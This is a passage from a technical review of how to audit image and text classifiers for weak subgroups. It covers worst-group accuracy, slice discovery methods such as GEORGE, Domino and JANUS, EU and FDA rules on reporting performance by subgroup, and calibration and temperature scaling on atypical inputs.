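Algorithm 1 is the most biased of the five by difference and the least biased by ratio. By N it is the second least biased, even though the three ranked as more biased recognise far more women and men. An Asian woman choosing among them would want algorithm 5 and avoid algorithm 1. A measure of the gap between groups does not show how reliable a classifier is for either group, so anyone who publishes one should also publish the error rates.

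The proposal also assumes samples of equal size from both groups. For the classifier with 96% and 60% accuracy, N is only 19, but a random sample would need about 1,900 cases to contain 19 from the rare subgroup. Detecting this gap still takes far fewer rare cases than measuring it to within 5 points, which required 369.

Worst-group accuracy avoids the problem with algorithm 1 because a classifier that is equally bad for every subgroup still scores low. It is the lowest accuracy for any listed subgroup, regardless of how common each subgroup is in use. But it depends entirely on which subgroups are listed. Splitting a subgroup in two can lower the score but never raise it, so a developer who audits more thoroughly will tend to report a worse result.

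Chance also pushes measured worst-group accuracy down. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 subgroups, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will average about 81%, because some subgroup's sample will happen to contain more errors than expected. Testers can correct for this by finding the worst subgroup on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

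Atypicality scores let researchers measure performance from the most typical inputs to the least typical without defining any subgroups. Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted test inputs by atypicality, cut them into quantiles (slices with equal numbers of inputs) and calculated accuracy and ECE for each slice. For data with very unequal class sizes, they sorted by class rarity instead. They found that accuracy fell and ECE rose towards the atypical end. Users can use such results to judge whether to trust the classifier less on more atypical inputs.

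However, the accuracy of each slice is still an average. Suppose the whole 1% subgroup is atypical enough to fall in the top tenth of inputs, and the classifier is 96% accurate on everything else. Accuracy in the top tenth is then 92.4%, which looks like a mild decline. With 100 slices, accuracy in the top one would be the subgroup's true 60%, but in a test set of 1,000 that slice would hold only ten inputs. If the network does not rate the subgroup as atypical, as with unpigmented melanomas that resemble pink spots, the subgroup's errors are scattered over many slices, and adding more slices will not reveal them.

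Measuring ECE takes even more data than measuring accuracy, because random deviations in either direction count as error. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, a bin of ten predictions at 90% confidence has an average gap of 7 points between accuracy and confidence. With 100 predictions, the gap is 2.4 points. This random error is also larger when accuracy is closer to 50%, so part of a rise in ECE on more atypical examples can be an artefact of small samples.

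Testers can put an upper bound on a subgroup's average loss without subgroup labels or an atypicality score. They average the loss over a fixed fraction of the test cases, such as the 1% with the highest loss. No subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the test set can have a higher average loss than this, because the average already covers the worst cases. The bound applies even to subgroups nobody has thought of.

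The guarantee is usually far too pessimistic, because the worst 1% of cases are a mixture of unrelated mistakes and no real subgroup consists only of mistakes. If the measure counts errors instead of using cross-entropy loss, it is useless for most classifiers, because the worst 1% of cases are all errors whether a classifier gets 4.4% or 20% of cases wrong.

Wrong labels in the test set can badly distort this measure. Suppose a harmless lesion is labeled "melanoma". A classifier that gives "harmless" a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.6, while a better classifier that gives it 99.9% has a loss of 6.9. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the worst 1% of cases may consist mostly of mislabeled ones, and the score will then get worse as the classifier improves. Someone should look at the worst cases before drawing conclusions from their average.

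### When the plain average is the right measure

There is a good case for using the plain average if all errors are equally harmful and each subgroup's share in use matches its share in the test. The expected harm per input is then the harm of one error times the error rate. Out of a million inputs, the classifier with 96% accuracy on common inputs and 60% on rare ones makes 43,600 errors. An alternative with 95.5% and 70% accuracy has a much better worst-group accuracy, but it makes 4,950 more errors on common inputs and only 1,000 fewer on rare ones. For sorting holiday photographs, there seems to be no reason to prefer the alternative.

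The alternative becomes better here once an error on the rare subgroup does at least five times as much harm as an error on the common one. A missed unpigmented melanoma could easily do more than five times as much harm as a needless biopsy. An average could still account for this difference by weighting each error by its harm, so long as people can agree on the weights and the subgroups' shares remain stable.

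The plain average also needs no subgroup labels, has the smallest margin of error for a given random test set, and gives developers no chance to choose subgroups that make the model look good. For these reasons, it makes sense to report the average alongside subgroup results.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, has rules on subgroup performance for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers listed uses such as recruitment and AI in certain regulated products. *Article 10* requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

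*Article 15* requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An overall figure could satisfy that article. *Article 13* adds that the instructions must give the performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". *Annex IV* covers the technical documentation, which is for authorities. It lists accuracy for specific groups along with overall accuracy and does not repeat "when appropriate" there, although its contents apply only as relevant to the system.

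None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission can also limit some requirements for those products where product law already gives equal protection.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The Act's articles set no minimum number of test cases per group, no maximum acceptable gap and no rule for choosing the groups. A provider could therefore report 60% accuracy for a group from only ten cases, unless the standards or the authorities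 require more.

The Digital Omnibus removes one obstacle to subgroup testing. Providers may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find out whether a system works worse for some people. The amended AI Act lets them use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, provided they protect it and delete it afterwards. The original Act already allowed this for providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extends the permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI.

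The articles refer to groups of people, which suits subgroups defined by skin tone or age better than those defined by kind of input. It is debatable whether patients with an unpigmented melanoma count as a group. A provider that knows its classifier does badly on such lesions would still have to disclose this, because Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy.

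The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients as well as overall. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a system does and how well it performs. It is marked "Not for Implementation". An FDA agenda lists the final version among the guidance the agency still plans to publish, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version would not bind manufacturers, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

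## Finding weak subgroups that nobody has labelled

A subgroup audit can only find gaps between the groups it compares, and most audits define those groups by whatever attributes the records contain, such as age and sex. Those attributes may have little to do with what makes an image hard to classify. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a network that looked for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays was right for 88% of men and 87% of women, but its accuracy differed by up to 31 percentage points between groups that an automatic search found in the same test images. Among the recorded attributes, the direction of the X-ray beam mattered more than sex. The network found 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam entered through the back, but 46% when it entered through the chest, which magnifies the heart in the image.

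Weak subgroups also appear in skin images. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, sorted close-up photographs of lesions into seven groups by appearance. In the two weakest groups, a network that separated malignant from benign lesions had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.62. One group was 64% male, with most patients over 60, while the other was 61% female, with most patients 60 or younger. An audit by sex or age would have mixed both groups with easier images. The published percentages imply that the two groups had only 77 and 97 test images, so their AUROCs are rough estimates.

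### Expert lists and error reviews

The most direct remedy is for an expert to list every kind of case that matters before testing and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. The training set needs no new labels, and a professional body could set a standard list. But the expert may leave out an important subgroup, and nobody has time to label every combination of disease, patient and camera. A list can also go out of date when a new treatment leaves new marks on the images.

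Alternatively, an expert can look through the classifier's mistakes for something they have in common. A radiologist noticed the collapsed lungs without chest drains this way. Error review takes less work, because people need to label only the subgroups that look suspicious, and it can reveal subgroups that nobody would have thought to list. However, the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, which is difficult if the subgroup is rare. For example, if a classifier is right on 96% of common inputs and 60% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data, it makes about 44 mistakes in a test set of 1,000, of which about four come from the subgroup. The reviewer would have to notice that those four belong together.

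Errors alone are also poor evidence that a subgroup is weak. If most errors are on dark photographs, the classifier is worse on dark photographs only if they make up a smaller share of its correct predictions. To confirm the suspicion about drains, the radiologist therefore had to record whether a drain was present for every collapsed lung in the test set, including those the network had found.

### Clustering the embeddings of one class

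A computer can do part of the searching, usually in the network's embedding. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The prediction depends only on the embedding, so if two subgroups of a class had the same distribution there, the network would be equally accurate on both. A subgroup with much lower accuracy must therefore be distributed differently in the embedding.

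Clustering within a class can also catch the unpigmented melanoma that gets a low atypicality score because it resembles harmless pink spots. Clustering only the melanomas removes the pink spots from the comparison, so the lesion stands apart from the rest of its class. This requires the true labels, so it works on test data but not on a new patient.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the idea on X-rays with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. They divided the embeddings of each class into two, three, four and five clusters in turn. For each number of clusters, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and kept the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they chose the one whose centres were furthest apart.

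This worked well for collapsed lungs. Images with drains made up 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a doctor who compared the two would probably have noticed the drains. It failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Images with degenerative joint disease, on which the network did badly, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, and images with metal hardware made up 29% and 26%. The network's embedding evidently did not separate these subgroups clearly enough for k-means to find them.

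Sohoni and colleagues built a more careful version, called GEORGE, which first reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions and then clusters each class separately. In their experiments, standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subgroups with many errors. Increasing the number of clusters recovered the small ones but also produced spurious ones, which made the classifier look worse than it was. GEORGE therefore deliberately splits the data into too many clusters, then discards those that are not clearly distinct from their neighbours.

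The accuracy on the worst cluster then serves as an estimate of the accuracy on the worst subgroup. Sohoni and colleagues checked this on datasets where they knew the subgroups:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high digits, with few 8s | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or other hair | 95.7% | 59.1% | 41.1% |

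The estimate is far better than the overall accuracy, but it is too optimistic by 13 points for birds and 18 points for hair. The clusters were impure. In the training images, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but only 13% of its members were blond men.

GEORGE also found a subgroup that the dataset did not label. In most runs on a collection of skin images, it split the benign lesions photographed without a coloured patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one cluster and less than 7% in the other, so the network had separated the cases that doctors also found difficult.

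### Using labels and predictions as well

Slice discovery is an automatic search for unlabelled subgroups, called slices, on which a model makes many errors. GEORGE clusters images by their embeddings and calculates error rates afterwards. Later methods use the errors in the search itself. Spotlight, for example, looks for a dense region of the embedding space where the average loss is high.

Domino, from 2022, groups inputs that are alike in appearance, in true label and in predicted label. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write its objective as

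Σ over inputs of log Σ over slices of P(S) × P(u | S) × [P(y | S) × P(ŷ | S)]^γ

Here P(S) is the share of inputs in slice S, u is an input's embedding, y is its true label, and ŷ is its predicted label. Domino chooses the slices that maximize this sum. If most images in a slice are labelled "melanoma" but most are predicted "harmless", the slice is a group of similar-looking missed cancers.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose a missed melanoma could go into either of two equally large slices. Its embedding is twice as likely under slice A, but its combination of label and prediction is nine times as likely under slice B. Slice A is the better fit by two to one at γ = 0, but B is better by 4.5 to one at γ = 1 and by more than a billion to one at γ = 10, the value Liu and colleagues used. Densities can also differ by factors of that size in an embedding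 with many dimensions, so γ = 10 is less extreme than it looks. A high γ still pushes Domino towards grouping inputs by how the classifier handled them.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* shows how using predictions to form groups can affect the results. A version of Domino that leaves out the true labels but keeps the predictions divided 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. In the worst group, the network called almost every image positive, so its accuracy of 61% was roughly the share of images that really were positive. Collecting the positive predictions of any imperfect classifier could produce such a group. Much of the gap between 61% and the overall accuracy of 87% therefore comes from the way the search forms groups.

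Other groups in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* are more informative. The second-worst had an accuracy of 76%, and the researchers saw from the images that it contained many patients with pacemakers. In a group with many heavy men, the network found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. But some groups had no evident common feature. The list of weak subgroups also depends on the embedding used in the search. When the researchers replaced a general image model with a medical one, the accuracy gaps stayed about the same, but four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, whereas none had been before.

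### How well do the methods find known weak groups?

Nobody knows the true subgroups in most real data, so researchers usually test slice discovery on datasets with a weakness they already know or have planted. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several methods in this way. For each known weak group they took the best-matching slice, looked at its ten most typical members, and counted how many belonged to the group. These are the average shares for one of the network designs they tested:

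| Data | k-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11% | 5% | 22% | 72% | 78% |
| Celebrity portraits | 17% | 0% | 49% | 63% | 92% |
| Cats and dogs | 21% | 20% | 83% | 70% | 82% |
| Sums of two digits | 5% | 5% | 17% | 44% | 95% |

A slice can be poor even when its ten leading examples are good. On the bird pictures, 72% of the leading examples in Domino's slices came from the right group, but only 17% of all the slices' members did. In CB-SLICE's slices, 70% of all members came from the right group.

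CB-SLICE works only with networks that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the predicted class in misclassified images, and clusters those images by how strongly the network predicts each concept. Each cluster, or slice, comes with the concepts that set it apart.

Sometimes all the leading concepts in a slice are right but the predicted class is still wrong. Konforti and colleagues trace this to combinations that are rare in training. In the digit task, most pairs of 1s were red. The network recognised both digits in a pair of grey 1s but added them wrongly because it had seen few such pairs. Correct concepts with a wrong class are therefore a direct sign of a rare subgroup, which the other methods in the comparison do not provide.

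However, CB-SLICE had an advantage in this comparison because its concepts included the attributes that defined the weak groups, which were the background of the bird pictures and the colour of the digits. Someone looking for an unknown weakness may not have a concept for it. The scoring also penalises the other methods by counting a slice that reveals a real but unlisted weakness as a miss.

Liu and colleagues tested Domino on a rare group, side-view X-rays, which made up only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart. When Domino used image embeddings, 62% of the ten leading examples in its best slice came from this group, compared with 30% of all misclassified images. The figure was 91% when it used embeddings of the image files' metadata, which records the view. But the researchers had raised the group's share of the test set to 20%, or 60 of 300 images, whereas its training share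 would have given at most six.

### When the records are missing

Hospitals often know which attributes they want to check but lack records of them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that estimates attributes such as age group, image quality or lesion location from the image itself. CAPRA corrects these estimates using a small set of images with real records, and keeps the estimates as probabilities instead of forcing every image into one group. On eye photographs, real records for 5% of the data were enough to provide most of the benefit of such records.

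For the attribute along which performance varied most, CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded ones for 83% of eye photographs, 82% of skin images and 71% of chest X-rays. Despite this agreement, the performance gaps were 5, 33 and 6 points between the recorded groups but 19, 11 and 23 points between CAPRA's. An audit that relied on CAPRA's groups would have exaggerated the gaps for eye photographs and chest X-rays and missed most of the gap for skin images. CAPRA also checks only attributes chosen in advance, so it fills in missing labels but does not discover new kinds of subgroup.

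### Can people tell what a slice has in common?

A slice is of little use unless someone can say what is in it. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with a measure they call commonality. For each number in the embedding, they count how many training images of a class make it active. The score of a new image, using the class that the network predicts, is

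commonality = (sum of the counts for the numbers active in this image) / (sum of all the counts)

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, active in 900, 600 and 100 of the training melanomas. An image that activates the first two scores (900 + 600)/1,600, or 0.94, and an image that activates only the third scores 100/1,600, or 0.06. The network made more errors on test images with unusually low scores. On handwritten digits, it got 11% of these images wrong, compared with 0.9% of all test images. On photographs of cats and dogs, it got 17 to 21% of them wrong, depending on which published figures are used, compared with 10.5% overall.

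Twenty volunteers, in nine small groups, then compared the 25 lowest-scoring images of a class with the 25 highest-scoring. Eight groups noticed that the low-scoring 4s had a closed, triangular top, six noticed a bar through the low-scoring 7s, and six noticed that the low-scoring cats were light in colour. The researchers counted the training images and found that all three kinds were rare, making up 6% of the 4s, 13% of the 7s and under 10% of the cats. When they looked at 25 misclassified cats, they could hardly find a common feature, so an ordinary error review would probably have missed the light-coloured cats.

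This is encouraging, but the task was easier than a real audit. The volunteers worked or studied in a computer science department and knew that the first set showed under-represented images. They also had to find what made images rare, and a classifier is not always less accurate on rare images. The volunteers described only the low-scoring cats, of which the network misclassified 19 of 144 (13%). They never saw the low-scoring dogs, where its error rate was higher, at 14 of 46 (30%).

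Software can also suggest a name for a slice, but the name may be wrong. For a slice of misclassified women in the celebrity portraits, Domino's top keywords included "man", and another tool's included "native". Konforti and colleagues warn that explanations from a separate language model can carry that model's biases.

### Weak by chance

Testing many named subgroups produces false alarms, and an automatic search can test far more groups. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4.4% of every kind of input. If we randomly divide 5,000 test inputs into 1,000 groups of five, there is a 55% chance that at least one group contains three or more errors, which is an accuracy of 40% or less. With groups of 50, an accuracy that low would practically never occur. Slice discovery is more likely than a random division to produce such false alarms because it looks for a division that makes some groups appear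 bad.

Without a minimum group size, the search tends towards tiny groups. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how to find the group that differs most from the whole population. They prove that the best group must be uniform inside, because any part that differed more than the rest would be a better answer on its own. By the same reasoning, a search over a finite list of errors ends with a single misclassified image, which has an error rate of 100%.

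Many methods multiply a group's difference by its size. This ranks tiny groups lower, but a group can still rank highly by chance. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, one group with 8% of the population was truly different, and another with 15% was not. With 30 examples from the first group, the second ranked higher in more than 20% of trials. They prefer to set a minimum group size and look for the most different group above it.

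As with named subgroups, the standard protection is to measure again on data held out from the search. For example, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined a language model's answers to 115 questions about long documents. In the half of the questions used for the search, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower when the documents were dense with names. In the held-out half, the difference was 5 points.

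Their own procedure, JANUS, adds a comparison with decoys. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and goes as follows:

1. For each property, calculate the difference in error rate between the examples that have it and those that do not.
2. Make decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. Any difference that a decoy shows is due to chance.
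3. For a given threshold, estimate the share of false findings as (number of properties / number of decoys) × (decoys above the threshold) / (properties above the threshold), and use the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%.
4. Report a property only if, in the held-out half, the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

For example, if five of 41 properties and two of 100 decoys exceed a threshold, the estimated share of false positives among the five properties is 41/100 × 2/5, or about 16%, which is too high.

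JANUS confirmed six of ten properties in a test with a built-in difficulty, where the model had to follow a chain of three table lookups. On two public question sets, it confirmed none of the 48 properties. SliceLine, a tool that searches for combinations of properties with many errors, found a group with a 93% error rate in one of these sets. This group may be real, but the search alone doesn't show that.

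The decoys do not seem to be the valuable part of JANUS, though. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs on the set with 41 properties. With the same held-out check, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction from 1995 that adjusts the significance threshold for the number of tests, did so in 1.4% of runs. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to 3.7%.

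In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) split patients by one recorded variable at a time and stop when no variable passes a test corrected for the number of candidates. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, the method repeatedly picked out age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. They still advise checking whether the pattern holds without the smallest groups.

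Strict checks also miss real weaknesses. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with 55 to 80 examples in each half, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time, even though the property applied to half of the examples. Fresh data protect only against chance findings. In the enlarged-heart study, the group of positive predictions was just as weak on held-out images because the same rule formed it again.

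### The rarest subgroups

Nearly every method here has a minimum subgroup size, whether stated or not. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images, and CAPRA leaves out groups below a size threshold. Liu and colleagues found that Domino's clustering favours larger groups. In their test with wrong labels, where the weak group made up 20% of 300 test images, more than half of the runs that used only metadata produced no valid slice.

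A subgroup's number of examples matters more for clustering than its share of the data. GEORGE found the 8s when they made up only 1.2% of their class, but that was about 300 images, and 8s look quite different from other digits. In the imaginary skin clinic, a random test set of 1,000 photographs contains about five unpigmented melanomas, far too few to form a cluster.

The clinic could get round this by searching its archive of unlabelled photographs, which may be far larger than its test set. The version of Domino in the enlarged-heart study needs no true labels, so doctors would only have to diagnose a sample from each suspicious cluster. But without labels, the clinic can no longer restrict the search to melanomas. If the network confuses unpigmented melanomas with pink spots, the two will share a cluster in which pink spots outnumber the melanomas 20 to one.

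A score for single images, such as commonality or atypicality, does not require a cluster, so it can place even one strange lesion at the top of a list for a doctor to inspect. It will not rank the lesion highly, though, if the network represents it as an ordinary pink spot. The expert's list of subgroups is still the best tool for such cases, since dermatologists already know that unpigmented melanomas exist.

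Once a few members of a subgroup are known, software can help to find more. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier on a language model's internal representations of online comments to recognise members of a given slice. Their method repeatedly selected the comments with the least certain predictions for human labelling. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Slices with typical words, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise than those defined by readers' reactions. People had already defined all of these slices, so the experiment tested how few labels are needed to recognise a known slice, not whether the method can discover a new one. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for a subgroup that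 makes up 0.5% of the data, since a classifier that always answers "no" would be right 99.5% of the time.

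## Whether a classifier's confidence warns of atypical inputs

A search for weak subgroups needs many labelled examples at once. When a classifier is in use, inputs arrive one at a time, and its own confidence is often the only sign that a prediction may be wrong. In most experiments, confidence falls less than accuracy does on unusual inputs, so a doctor cannot rely on it to show which predictions to check.

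### Calibration from typical to atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured this mostly on networks that other researchers had already trained. They used three sizes of ResNet for ImageNet, WideResNet28 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the 2019 language model RoBERTa for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

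The ECE, calculated with ten bins of confidence, generally rose from the most typical fifth of the test inputs to the most atypical:

| Network and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
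| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |

The most atypical fifth has the highest ECE in every row. On CIFAR-100, confidence and accuracy agree almost perfectly for the most typical images but differ by 37 percentage points for the most atypical. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the miscalibration is in the most atypical fifth. The ECE of the whole CIFAR-10 test set can be no higher than the average of the five values, 0.033, so it would give little indication that this fifth has an ECE of 0.142.

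Chance cannot explain the pattern. Each fifth of the ImageNet test images has about 5,000 predictions, and a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of at most about 0.015 on a sample of that size.

The results for Alpaca-7B, the small language model, are less regular. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided its inputs into quarters by atypicality. On film reviews, the ECE rose from 0.023 in the most typical quarter to 0.063 in the most atypical. Across the four quarters, in the same order, it was 0.180, 0.165, 0.169 and 0.202 on news articles, and 0.139, 0.217, 0.238 and 0.207 on a set of short questions. Accuracy fell steadily as atypicality rose on all three datasets. The published accuracies suggest that each quarter of the short questions had only 125 examples, so those ECE values are rough.

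### Predictions of equal confidence

A doctor mainly needs to know whether a prediction made with 90% confidence is less likely to be correct for an atypical lesion than for a typical one. A higher ECE on atypical inputs doesn't quite answer this, because typical inputs mostly get very high confidence and are mostly classified correctly, which leaves little room for a gap between their confidence and accuracy.

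A classifier's confidence seems to be less reliable on atypical inputs. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped ImageNet predictions by both confidence and atypicality, predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident than those on typical inputs in the same confidence range.

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* tested this on its 504 ImageNet classifiers. It measured how isolated each image was by the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours among held-out images, then compared the most isolated fifth with the least isolated fifth. The researchers drew 10,000 predictions from one group, matched each with a prediction of similar confidence from the other, and then repeated this with the groups swapped. Accuracy differed significantly between the matched groups in more than 80% of the classifiers, and in 72% after a Bonferroni correction.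 With groups this size, a difference of about one percentage point is significant, so these figures show that the problem is common but don't measure how large it is.

Among the more accurate classifiers, the difference was larger in transformers, a newer design, than in convolutional networks such as ResNet. Some newer families of image classifier are well calibrated on average, but a given confidence level may still correspond to a different accuracy on unusual images.

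Overfitting is a likely cause of the network's overconfidence in sparse regions. Accuracy there was 32 percentage points higher on training images than on held-out images, compared with 0.6 points in dense regions. In Feldman's terms, the network had memorised many of the isolated training images. This may well have improved its accuracy on similar images, but it also made the network confident in regions where it is often wrong.

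### A theorem about overconfidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence rises with atypicality in logistic regression, a linear classifier like a network's last layer but applied directly to the input. For two classes, it turns a score s, the weighted sum of the input's numbers, into a probability:

P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The theorem assumes that each input consists of d independent numbers from a standard bell curve, so the inputs form a single round cloud. It also assumes that the true probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly, with small weights, and that the number of training examples n is large, with d a small, fixed fraction of n. An input's atypicality is half its squared distance from the centre of the cloud.

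Under these assumptions, if inputs are split into equal-sized groups by atypicality, the classifier is overconfident on average in every group, and more so in the more atypical groups. The problem gets worse with fewer training examples.

Weights fitted to limited data contain random errors, which tend to make the scores too extreme. Suppose every fitted score is 25% too large. For an input near the centre with a true score of 0.2, the classifier gives 56% when the true probability is 55%. For an input further out, with a true score of 0.8, it gives 73% instead of 69%. The gap would shrink again at very high scores, where both probabilities approach 100%, but most scores stay below that range if the weights are small.

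The theorem supports a weaker claim than the experiments do. In its proof, the amount of overconfidence depends only on the confidence. The classifier is more overconfident on distant inputs because they tend to get more extreme scores, so the theorem does not explain why predictions on atypical inputs are worse at equal confidence. The effect may also be tiny, because in a 1,000-dimensional cloud of inputs, the furthest fifth lies only about 6% further from the centre than the nearest fifth.

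Being far from the centre is also different from belonging to a rare subgroup. The theorem is about a single cloud with no subgroups. A real rare subgroup could lie anywhere, including close to the centre of a common one.

### One temperature for every input

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number τ, the temperature, before the softmax:

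pₖ = exp(zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Developers choose τ after training to minimize cross-entropy loss on a separate calibration set. A temperature τ above 1 lowers the confidence. With scores of 2.0 for "melanoma" and 0.5 for "other", the confidence is 82% at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 1.5 and 68% at τ = 2. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes a prediction or the accuracy.

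When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each level of atypicality, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. A single temperature is a compromise between these values, so it can leave the classifier overconfident on atypical inputs and underconfident on typical ones.

Their alternative, atypicality-aware recalibration, lets the temperature vary with the input and adds a correction for each class:

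log p_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log p(y | x) + S_y + constant

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

Here p(y | x) is the network's original probability for class y, a(x) is the input's atypicality, and S_y is the correction for class y. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying by φ has the same effect as a temperature of 1/φ. Fitting three numbers for φ and one for each class on the calibration set took less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

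Suppose a network gives an odd-looking lesion a 70% chance of being harmless and a 30% chance of being a melanoma. If φ is 0.5 for this lesion, and the correction is 0.6 for melanoma and 0 for harmless, the probability of melanoma rises to 54%, and the predicted class changes from harmless to melanoma. Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class.

The two methods gave these ECE values:

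| Network and data | Typical fifth, one temperature | Typical fifth, atypicality-aware | Atypical fifth, one temperature | Atypical fifth, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
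| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

Temperature scaling alone removes much of the miscalibration on atypical inputs. On CIFAR-100, for example, it reduces ECE on the most atypical fifth of inputs from 0.371 to 0.105. But it increases ECE on the most typical fifth for four of the six networks, raising ResNet18's from 0.017 to 0.031. Atypicality-aware recalibration corrects this for three of those four and further reduces ECE on the most atypical fifth for five of the six.

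Adjusting the temperature for atypicality brings no gain on CIFAR-100, and the gain on ImageNet depends on how one measures atypicality. With distances to the nearest training examples instead of fitted Gaussians, the ECE in the last fifth was 0.038 for ResNet50, compared with 0.039 for a single temperature, and 0.037 for ResNet152, compared with 0.036. Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that a temperature chosen perfectly for every level of atypicality is at least as good as a single one, but the proof does not cover a quadratic formula fitted to limited data.

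ProCal, the method proposed in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, rests on the same idea. It estimates how often predictions are right for each combination of confidence and distance to neighbours, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. The paper evaluates it with a version of ECE that bins predictions by both quantities. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with very uneven numbers per species, temperature scaling reduced this error from 0.049 to 0.023, and adding ProCal reduced it further to 0.014. Another standard method reached 0.016 without using distance, and adding ProCal to it did not help.

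### Rare classes

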